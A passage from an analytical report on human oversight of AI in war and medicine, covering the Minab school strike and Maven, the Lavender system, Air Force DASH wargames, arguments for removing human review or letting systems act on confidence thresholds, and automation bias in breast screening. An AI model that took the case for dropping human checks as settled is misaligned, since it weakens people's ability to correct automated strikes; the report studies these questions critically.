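A separate UN communication in July mentioned a total of at least 168 deaths, without calling the figure final. The number 168 therefore appears both as a count of children and as a count of all deaths, and one of the two may be a mistake. The UN mission's figure is the only one here from an investigation by a body not involved in the war.

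The school was one of a great many targets. The Decoder reports that Maven, with Claude inside it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and cites a Wall Street Journal figure of more than 3,000 targets hit in the first days. Neither figure is a reliable count of strikes on 28 February alone, because the first counts suggestions and the second covers several days.

A thousand decisions in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but analysts could check a building that had stood for years before the war began, so fixed sites did not have to create the time pressure of the Patriot problem. Working 12-hour shifts, 42 analysts could spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets in two days. Some sites would need much more than an hour, but that would be enough time to search business listings.

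The military was short of people to check targets. Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a dying career field during two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017, he said, he could barely find people to fill targeting posts. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

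### Competing accounts of the failure

Within weeks, commentators were arguing over whether AI had chosen the school. Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed people. They said the base was a "deliberate" target that analysts had selected long in advance, while AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Officials told the New York Times much the same and called the strike "human error in wartime".

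In September, Bloomberg attributed a larger role in the strike to AI. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg, the unpublished Pentagon inquiry found outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day, and that some Centcom staff had trusted its recommendations too much.

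| Account | What went wrong | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor, March, by Albergotti | Analysts missed changes in the images and public information about the school | Little or none |
| Los Angeles Times, as told by The Decoder | The 2019 note never reached the target database | Maven suggested targets quickly while the databases behind them were old |
| CNN, July, as told by The New Arab | Commanders bypassed alerts about old intelligence | None mentioned |
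| Bloomberg, September, as told by EconoTimes | The record was wrong, planning was rushed and no civilian-harm specialist looked | Maven recommended the site and some staff trusted it too much |

The four accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, since all of them start from an outdated record. They mainly disagree about whether Maven's recommendation made people more confident in that record. Bloomberg's sources were better placed to know, because they took part in the internal review, while most of Albergotti's account describes what "would have" happened under normal practice. The early evidence was also mixed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes the officials who spoke of human error, but it also describes a preliminary assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

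Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can compare more images and search more public records than people can. That may be true of a system assigned to check whether a site is still military. But according to Bloomberg, Centcom's AI-assisted system took the label from the database and passed the site along.

Nearly everything known about the human approval comes from anonymous sources. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and insisted that humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. General David Petraeus, a former Centcom commander, gave his own view in October that a person had made the final call. The Pentagon has not said whether anyone ran the optional vetting, though a former senior intelligence official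 considered it unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. It is also unclear whether reviewers asked for the software comparison of old and new images.

An officer from outside Centcom submitted a report on the strike in April, and Centcom kept it. EconoTimes reports that senior officials planned to hold back publication until after the November midterm elections, and that on 23 October there was still no release date. The usual damage assessment was also incomplete. Its third and final phase reviews all the relevant intelligence, and three sources told Cohen that nobody had ordered it by early July. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that phase. The sources suspected another motive, because a year earlier a third-phase assessment by the DIA had contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and the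 agency's director later lost his job. While the strikes on Iran went on, only a handful of officers had access to interviews that might have helped commanders avoid a similar mistake.

### Approving a picture that others assembled

A commander who approves a strike is deciding whether to hit a given target, such as a naval base, now. The information that would have saved the school concerns an earlier question, whether the building belongs to a naval base. Other people and programs have settled that question before the target reaches the commander. The commander can therefore act in good faith and follow every rule about proportionality and timing without checking whether the building was correctly identified.

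Extra reviewers don't help if they all consult the same record. Suppose that 10 entries in a list of 1,000 targets are wrong and that three people review every target in turn. If each reviewer looks at fresh evidence and independently catches nine errors in ten, a wrong entry has a chance of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, of getting past all three, so probably none of the ten will stay on the list. If all three reviewers compare each target with the database it came from, the two will match every time and all ten wrong entries will stay on the list, each with the same three approvals on file as a target checked against fresh evidence.

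Targeting errors like this can happen without AI. On 7 May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, when they meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that none of the databases used to validate targets had the embassy's correct location, and that no review had caught the mistake.

AI can still make the problem worse. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) identifies speed, scale and "cognitive outsourcing", meaning uncritical reliance on what an integrated platform presents. An analyst who opens a ten-year-old entry in a 1980s database has some reason to wonder about its age, but the same entry is harder to doubt when a modern program presents it as a ranked recommendation alongside hundreds of sound ones. This would explain the misplaced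 confidence that Bloomberg's sources described, though they did not report its cause.

CNN's report about the ignored alerts complicates the account that everyone acted in good faith. If the report is right, some senior commanders knew that their picture was old, though not what was wrong with it, and chose not to reopen the question despite having a reason to. They would have had decision authority and also a chance to influence orientation, a chance that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado barely had.

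### A Chinese ship and the Lavender system

During the same war, people did recheck a piece of intelligence in time. In spring 2026 an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four people familiar with the episode. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials re-examined the underlying intelligence. One source said the report was "entirely false".

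The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command gave an AI chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the findings as a standard intelligence report. Because the format was familiar, readers apparently assumed that the report had been prepared in the usual way. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Centcom had no immediate comment for the news agency AFP, whose account appears in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

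The officials who stopped the boarding succeeded because they went back to the raw material behind the written report. They could not have established what the ship was carrying from the report alone. It probably also helped that there was only one ship and that boarding it might have started a war with China, as one of CNN's sources feared, so the plan got more attention than a single entry in a list of 1,000 would.

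The Israeli army's earlier Lavender system combined a large number of targets with shallow human checks. Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about it for *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. They said that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war in Gaza. The army had checked a sample of several hundred by hand, found the system right about 90% of the time, and then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying data. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, and described having "zero added-value as a human".

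If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people were not militants. Checking for a male name or voice could remove a few of them, such as a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but it could not detect a male civilian who had a militant's old phone.

The Israeli military denied the central claim. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Part of the difference between the two accounts is that the military described what the rules require, while the officers described what people did under pressure. But the accounts also contradict each other about whether the system's output was used as a list of people to attack, and nobody outside the military has been able to settle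 that from its records.

In the Minab case, people had many opportunities to check but relied on an outdated entry. The officer in Abraham's account had 20 seconds and no duty to check further. Both cases would satisfy rules that require only human approval. The section on laws covers what the laws do require.

### What has changed since

Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The military has added more open-source information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use, but commanders still make the targeting decisions.

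A program that compares a target with public maps uses evidence from outside the target database, so its errors are less likely to coincide with the database's. Some targeting experts had suggested to the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with a service such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. That kind of check might well have flagged the school.

The new checks put an analyst back into the orientation stage if the analyst responds to a flag by opening the images and working out what the building is. For sites without a flag, the checks may have the opposite effect, by encouraging the errors of omission that students made in the automation-bias experiments.

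In the Minab case, if CNN's sources are right, the platform was already flagging old intelligence before the war, and senior commanders went ahead anyway. More warnings are of limited use if commanders can dismiss them when they are in a hurry. A firmer rule would automatically take a target off the list once its intelligence passed a certain age, until a named analyst had reviewed it again. This would leave fewer targets for the first day, so commanders who value speed would resist it.

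Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it detects that a barracks has become a clinic, a person still has to enter the correction in the record that everyone else uses. In 2019 an analyst recorded a change of this kind in one system, and nobody transferred it to the other.

### Who could be responsible in law

EconoTimes reports that the UN mission found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime, specifically directing an attack at a civilian object. Human Rights Watch focuses on the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, and considers the use of outdated intelligence a failure to meet it. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions places that duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes planning staff as well as the commander. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts that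 attackers must take feasible precautions.

These two findings require different proof. To establish a failure of precaution, it is enough to show that the attackers omitted a check they could reasonably have made. According to Just Security, the IRGC Navy's buildings on the same block were a lawful target, so the dispute is about the school building and what the attackers should have known about it. The legal test is based on the information reasonably available at the time, which included a visible playground, a school website and an analyst's note in the government's files.

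A war crime also requires that a particular person had a guilty state of mind, and lawyers disagree about which states of mind qualify. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted less in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, ruling that recklessness was enough for wilfully attacking civilians but negligence was not. An officer who trusted an apparently sound entry was at most negligent, while one who bypassed a warning that the intelligence was years out of date comes closer to recklessness. CNN's report about the alerts may therefore matter more to criminal responsibility than anything investigators find out about Maven.

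The commander who approved the target is the obvious person to hold criminally responsible, because they made the final decision. Superiors could share responsibility if they ordered the alerts bypassed, or if they knew or should have known of a crime and failed to prevent or punish it. The analyst who reported the change in 2019 would be hard to blame. The people who left the databases unconnected, or cut the staff who checked targets, probably did more to cause the deaths than any one reviewer, but criminal law rarely covers decisions so far removed from the attack.

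Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, so any prosecution would most likely have to come from American military courts, where negligence can amount to dereliction of duty. The military brought no criminal charges after an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people. It disciplined 16 of its members but did not charge them, reasoning that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

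The United States, as a state, can owe reparation for an unlawful strike even if no one is guilty of a crime, but suing it or the companies behind Maven in an American court would be difficult. After the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, families of the passengers sued the government and the makers of the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both because American law bars such suits over the military's combat activities in time of war. Families from Minab who sued Palantir or Anthropic would probably meet the same obstacle.

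## US Air Force planning experiments and the argument over speed

The evidence on Patriot and Minab comes mostly from inquiries held after people had died. The US Air Force has tried to measure in advance how people and software share decisions, using simulated battles called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). It ran three in Las Vegas in 2025. Software proposed ways to deal with a military problem, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, chose what to do. The software was much faster than the people, which bears on an older dispute over whether a person at the decision stage is a safeguard or just the slowest part of the loop.

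### The 2025 experiments

The Air Force divides command and control into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and each DASH wargame tested software for one small part of the process. Companies and a team of military programmers had about two weeks to write the software, working beside battle managers who told them what was wrong with it. Programmers used this feedback to rewrite the software between runs.

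In DASH 2, the software took in the simulated battlefield data and gave the battle manager a ranked list of options, often with reasons. The battle manager could choose from the list or overrule it. This put a human in the loop, at about level 3 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation.

Deb Henley of Air Force public affairs wrote two of the official accounts, Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, and Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Together with the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), they give these results:

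| | DASH 1, April | DASH 2, July | DASH 3, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Work out which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Match a weapon to a target | Build a whole plan |
| Speed | Decisions seven times faster with software | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Plans in under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people |
| Quantity | Three times as many valid solutions | 30 times as many options | Several plans per problem |
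| Quality | Errors on par with people's | Accuracy on par with people's | 97% of the best software's plans viable, against 48% of people's |

In DASH 1, the battle managers first worked without software and then faced similar scenarios with it, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that led the experiment, was more cautious than the press release. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds while people produced three in about 16 minutes, but not all of the software's plans were workable. The mistakes were subtle, and in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite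 Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather.

Both accounts can be right, since battle managers working alone make mistakes too. But a list of 300 options is useful only if the few at the top are sound, because nobody will read the rest. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and one correction to the software would have raised that to more than 90%. Neither figure shows how often the top option was valid.

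DASH 3 required complete plans, with routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. American, British and Canadian participants had an hour for problems that ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship that was adrift. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, says in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that the comparison was hard on the people because the organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside their normal training. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of new documents, which people under pressure tended to forget and the best software did not. The company behind the 97% figure had also worked hard to clean up the data and translate the written guidance so that its software could use them.

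The 97% belongs to the best tool, while the 48% covers people in general. Comparing the best with the best would be fairer.

Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating plans is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. If software did each step with 97% accuracy, and errors were independent, about two-thirds of plans (0.97¹³) would contain no errors.

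### What the experiments left out

The most important gap in the evidence about who should decide concerns the quality of the final human choice. Researchers collected data on the operators' performance and workload, but the published figures mostly describe the speed, number and validity of the options. They don't show how often a battle manager caught a bad option, accepted one or rejected a good one. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, was sceptical at first and came to trust the software, while describing some of its outputs as "about 80% solutions". Such trust is healthy if people keep looking for the missing 20%, but the results don't show whether they did.

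The DASH 3 simulation also did not fully include weather, which was the issue in Claude's example from DASH 2. Staff announced airfield closures and delays by hand instead. The 97% figure therefore can't show whether the software had learned to allow for clouds.

The 2025 results also do not include a test against an opponent trying to deceive the software. A plan that meets every rule for viability can still lose to an enemy who expects it. A German project, however, set automated fleets of uncrewed vessels against each other in about 5,000 simulated runs. Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) reports that tactics from large language models usually lost to those from specialised AI agents.

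In May 2026 the Air Force continued its own experiments by linking three kinds of tool. The first identified possible actions, the second matched weapons to them and the third built the plans. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia recalls that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, but could do five or six in that time with the software. A mistake by the first tool in such a chain could affect everything the others produce.

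In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis of the May data was still under way. He also said that a battle manager has no authority to order a cyber or space operation and must prepare the options for a general who does. The options the software selects may therefore pass through two people, and the general, who makes the final decision, is further from the data.

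Another DASH in July 2026 added rules of engagement that changed during the exercise. It also drew on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. These additions made the exercise more like facing a thinking opponent, but the official account gives no accuracy figures.

### How the person becomes the main delay

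Suppose, for illustration, that people take 19 minutes to make a plan and a commander takes 3 minutes to review it. The review is 14% of the 22-minute cycle. If software cuts planning time by 90%, to 1.9 minutes, the cycle falls to 4.9 minutes and the review becomes 61% of it, even though it still takes 3 minutes.

From there, software that planned instantly would save only another 1.9 minutes, while dropping the review would save 3, so anyone who wants more speed will start to consider cutting the review. Extra options add to the pressure. With ten plans to read, as in Claude's example, a reviewer with 3 minutes has 18 seconds for each, slightly less than the Israeli officer in the Lavender investigation spent on each target.

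However, the illustration leaves out the action stage. If the aircraft need 90 minutes to reach the target, faster planning cuts the whole operation from 112 minutes to about 95, and removing the review would cut that by only another 3%. The person is the main delay only where the action is very fast, as in missile defence or on a computer network.

### The argument for moving the person

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, starts with computer networks for much the same reason. The writer argues that a loop with a person at the decision stage runs at human speed, and that an enemy who lets machines complete the loop will be orders of magnitude faster. The article cites an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. That time fell to a year around 2021, a month in 2025 and a day in 2026.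 A defender who waits for someone to approve each repair may be too late to prevent an attack.

The writer also questions what a human reviewer contributes. Redoing the machine's work removes much of the reason to use the machine, but a reviewer who doesn't redo it may only be signing off. In a Microsoft case that didn't involve AI, engineers in China maintained US government systems through less skilled American "digital escorts", who entered the engineers' changes, often without understanding them. When review becomes a formality like this, it delays the military without adding safety. The writer proposes slowing the system or narrowing its task until a person can really check it, or else admitting that the machine is deciding. If the machine is deciding, responsibility falls mainly on the developers, testers, commanders and policymakers who settled what it may do.

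This is a good objection to any approval step, but the choice is often less stark because checking an answer can be much quicker than producing it. A battle manager who knows the weather forecast can reject an infrared weapon in seconds without rebuilding the plan. Errors that depend on information the reviewer lacks are much harder to catch.

The article calls for rules that separate reversible from irreversible actions, rather than autonomy everywhere. In many cases, speed matters less than whether an action can be undone, as a bad software repair usually can and an airstrike cannot.

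### Johnson's defence of human orientation

James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies, thinks the military's pursuit of speed misreads Boyd (*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, 2022). In his view, the loop is mainly about adapting to change, which orientation makes possible. Machine learning finds patterns in past data, but a wartime opponent reacts and tries to change the rules. People can look for the best explanation of something they have never seen. They can also ask whether the aim still makes sense, for example when restraint would achieve more than another attack.

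Johnson also doubts that armed forces can contain the effects by limiting AI to small tactical decisions. In a crisis, a tactical decision can have strategic consequences, and officers in a hurry may treat the machine's prediction as a judgement.

Johnson was writing about systems built for narrow tasks. General-purpose models have since made it harder to argue that software can't deal with unfamiliar problems, and in DASH 3 people had more trouble with unfamiliar material than the best software did. But those problems were only partly new, because the weapons came with spreadsheets of their capabilities and a commander had already stated the aim. Johnson's objection applies most strongly when no one has listed the capabilities or the aim is in doubt, and DASH 3 provides little evidence about such cases. His argument also depends on people orienting well, which the crew of the Vincennes failed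 to do when they mistook a climbing airliner for a descending fighter.

### Authority exercised in advance

People can also use their authority before the fight begins. *Untying the OODA Loop* (2026), by Sam White of the US Army War College, describes a move from Boyd's loop to "predict-act", in which a system acts automatically once its confidence in a prediction passes a preset threshold. White counts Phalanx and the Israeli Iron Dome missile defence system as existing examples. Under predict-act, the commander's main job is to set the limits. White would require near-certainty in an unclear confrontation short of war and accept lower confidence in fast defensive fighting. He also wants automatic "circuit-breakers" that warn commanders of deception, default responses that favour restraint, teams that try to fool their own side's systems, and random audits in which staff reconstruct the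 reasoning behind a machine's plan by hand.

Setting a confidence threshold for attacking means deciding how much one side's losses count against the other's. Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real, *M* the harm from ignoring a real threat, and *W* the harm from attacking something harmless. The expected harm is *pM* from waiting and (1 − *p*)*W* from attacking, so attacking does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *M*). If a wrongful attack is 19 times as bad as a missed threat, the threshold should be 19/20, or 95%. Whoever sets it there also accepts that one in 20 of the attacks made at exactly 95% confidence will be a mistake.

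That holds only if the machine's confidence is accurate. A reader commenting on White's article called confidence "calcified history", because it depends on training data, labels and assumptions about the enemy that people settled months or years earlier. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were also set in advance, and a returning Tornado met them.

In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) would leave the decision to use force to a person, who would also set the limits within which machines observe, orient and act. They call trading human accountability for speed "an unacceptable exchange". Machines would keep sampling the situation throughout, so that an approval would be less likely to rest on outdated information. A three-minute review would be no shorter, but the delay would do less harm. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett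 and Giordano (2026) would add compulsory human checkpoints at set levels of escalation.

### Deception, rare events and two automated sides

Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% may achieve little, because an enemy who wants to provoke an automatic response will try to create a signal that the system scores highly. Circuit-breakers can catch a deception that looks unusual but may miss a good one, which looks ordinary. Without a person, the system acts on the false picture sooner. A person helps only by checking a source that the enemy has not tampered with, and the reviewers at Minab showed that extra time does not guarantee such a check. Of White's proposals, the teams that attack their own side's systems look the most useful, because they can find weaknesses before an enemy does.

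Rare events are also hard because testing can't establish how well a system handles them. After *n* trials without a mistake, a tester can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is below 1% therefore takes about 300 flawless trials under realistic conditions, and there have been fewer than 300 crises between nuclear powers. Johnson notes that AI would have to learn about such crises from simulations. He cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 overrode a missile attack warning that turned out to have been triggered by light reflecting off clouds. Petrov judged well, but one success doesn't establish an error rate for people either.

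White's default of restraint has an advantage here because a machine can hold back without understanding the situation, as long as it can detect its own uncertainty. But a ship that holds fire while a real missile approaches may sink, so restraint is a safe default only where the defender can survive the delay.

When both sides automate, each side's action becomes the other's observation. White compares this to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when competing trading programs drove a fall that erased roughly a trillion dollars of market value in minutes. If each side answers an attack with 1.2 times the force it has just met, the force after ten responses is about six times the original. If each side answers with 0.8 times the force, it shrinks to about a tenth of the original. These results are the same at any speed, but speed determines whether anyone has time to step in. Ten responses take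 49 minutes at 4.9 minutes each, and ten seconds at one second each.

The argument from speed does worst on this test. Under this argument, one side should remove the person from the loop because the enemy might do so, and the enemy has the same reason. If both act on it, they create the conditions for what White calls an "algorithmic flash war". Restrained defaults reduce the force of each response, and compulsory checkpoints give people a chance to stop the escalation.

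The Flash Crash also offers some support for automatic halts. US regulators found that prices in a major futures market began to recover after the exchange's system paused trading for five seconds. But the exchange could stop every trader in that market at once, and nobody can do that to two hostile states. A government whose system halts must hope that the other side's system halts too.

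## Breast cancer screening: which cases go to the machine and which to the doctor

The Air Force's planning experiments did not show how well people choose among the options that software gives them. Medicine has better evidence, because a biopsy or a later diagnosis usually shows who was right. Breast cancer screening is one of the best-studied examples, and it is less hurried than air defence. A radiologist reads perhaps 50 scans an hour and, if unsure, can ask colleagues before the patient gets a result.

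European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every scan, because the second catches some cancers the first misses. But many countries are short of radiologists, and more than 99 scans in 100 show no cancer. Software could save much of this work if it could tell whether a scan needs two doctors, one or none.

### How the MASAI trial divided the work

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled nearly 106,000 women at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned half of them to standard double reading and half to reading with AI support. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's interim report, describe how the AI half worked:

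1. A program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Scans with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist. Scans with a score of 10 went to two, and the second could see the first one's assessment.
3. The radiologist saw the score from the start and read the scan. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologist then switched on marks that the software had placed around suspicious areas.
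4. The radiologist either cleared the woman or recalled her for further tests. Doubtful cases could go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

The software and the radiologist therefore shared the orientation stage. The arrangement was human-in-the-loop because no woman was recalled or cleared without a radiologist's decision. The software's score determined, without anyone's approval, how many radiologists read each scan, although a single reader could still bring in colleagues through a consensus meeting.

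Radiologists had the final say and often overruled the software. It flagged about 1% of scans as the riskiest, and radiologists in the trial were told to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women flagged this way, so they overruled the software about 400 times. This gave them regular practice at rejecting the machine's judgment, which a Patriot crew may not get because it might never see an engagement it should veto.

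The trial's designers also tried to put the software's influence to use. They expected a radiologist who knew that a scan was low-risk to recall fewer healthy women, and one who knew that a scan was high-risk to miss fewer cancers. The interim figures, from the first 40,000 or so women in the AI half, show how much the score told them:

| Risk score | Scans | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
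|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

Because the odds differ this much, a reader should treat the same faint shadow differently in a case from the first row than in one from the last. But a reader who expects to find nothing may look less carefully.

### What the trial found

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the main outcome in The Lancet in January 2026. Together with Hernström's counts, their results are as follows:

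| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms (women recalled who had no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
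| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI half had 83 more recalls and detected 76 more cancers, so it had only seven more false alarms. Radiologists also did 44.2% less reading over the whole trial. In the interim analysis, Lång and colleagues had put the reduction at 44.3%, which they estimated as 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

The main outcome was interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. The investigators set out to show that AI support would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. There were 12% fewer with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. AI support therefore met this limit, but the trial does not establish that it prevents interval cancers.

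The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI half, but the rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers there (82 against 93). Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some of them must be dangerous tumours caught early, which is the purpose of screening. Others may be overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have harmed the woman, and these raise the sensitivity figure just as much. Hernström and colleagues report somewhat reassuring evidence that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, and that the AI half had no more of the lowest-grade growths confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. Results from later screening rounds would help show how much of the gain is overdiagnosis.

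MASAI introduced the score, the marks and the new division of labour together, so it can't show which contributed most to the benefit. All the reading took place at one hospital unit, with one program and one make of scanner, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience.

### What happens when the software is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by researchers in Germany and the Netherlands in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

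| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's advice was right, but when it was wrong, the very experienced group gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the beginners, though still less than half the time. This group had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Dratsch had expected the beginners to follow bad advice but was surprised that the very experienced radiologists did too.

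These percentages compare good advice with bad advice, but don't show how the radiologists would have done with none. A later pilot study by Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham tested readers both with and without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial program. On cancers that the program failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on those scans.

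The program's false marks did no such harm. Of the healthy scans that the program wrongly marked, the readers correctly cleared 39% with its help and 21% without it. The program gave each mark a suspicion score as a percentage, and low scores may have helped by reassuring the readers. In one example, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a normal scan on their own, but only two did so after seeing the program's marks, which had scores of 35% or less.

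Chen's results match what happened in MASAI, where radiologists readily dismissed flags they thought were mistaken but struggled much more when the software gave no warning. The serious errors were what the earlier flight-simulator experiments called errors of omission, and the right to overrule the machine does little to prevent them.

AI support could still do well in Sweden because the laboratory studies used far more wrong advice than a clinic would see. Dratsch's fictitious system was wrong on 30% of the test scans, and Chen's program had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set. If a program misses one cancer in ten, a 32-point fall in detection on those cancers lowers overall detection by 3.2 points. An improvement of 3.6 points on the other nine-tenths would make up for it. Automation bias can therefore be severe on particular scans even when a system finds more cancers overall. The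 women whose cancers the software misses are still worse off than they would be with an unaided reader.

The Swedish protocol may also have helped, because radiologists read each scan before they switched on the software's marks. Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful bias in the false-alarm rate, but they warned that people might rely too much on the software once trials had shown it to be safe.

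### Detection after doctors became used to AI

Reliance might also affect doctors when the software is off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of performance. In late 2021 the centres introduced a program that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it only on some days.

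The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the program arrived and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The rate fell at all four centres, and the overall fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

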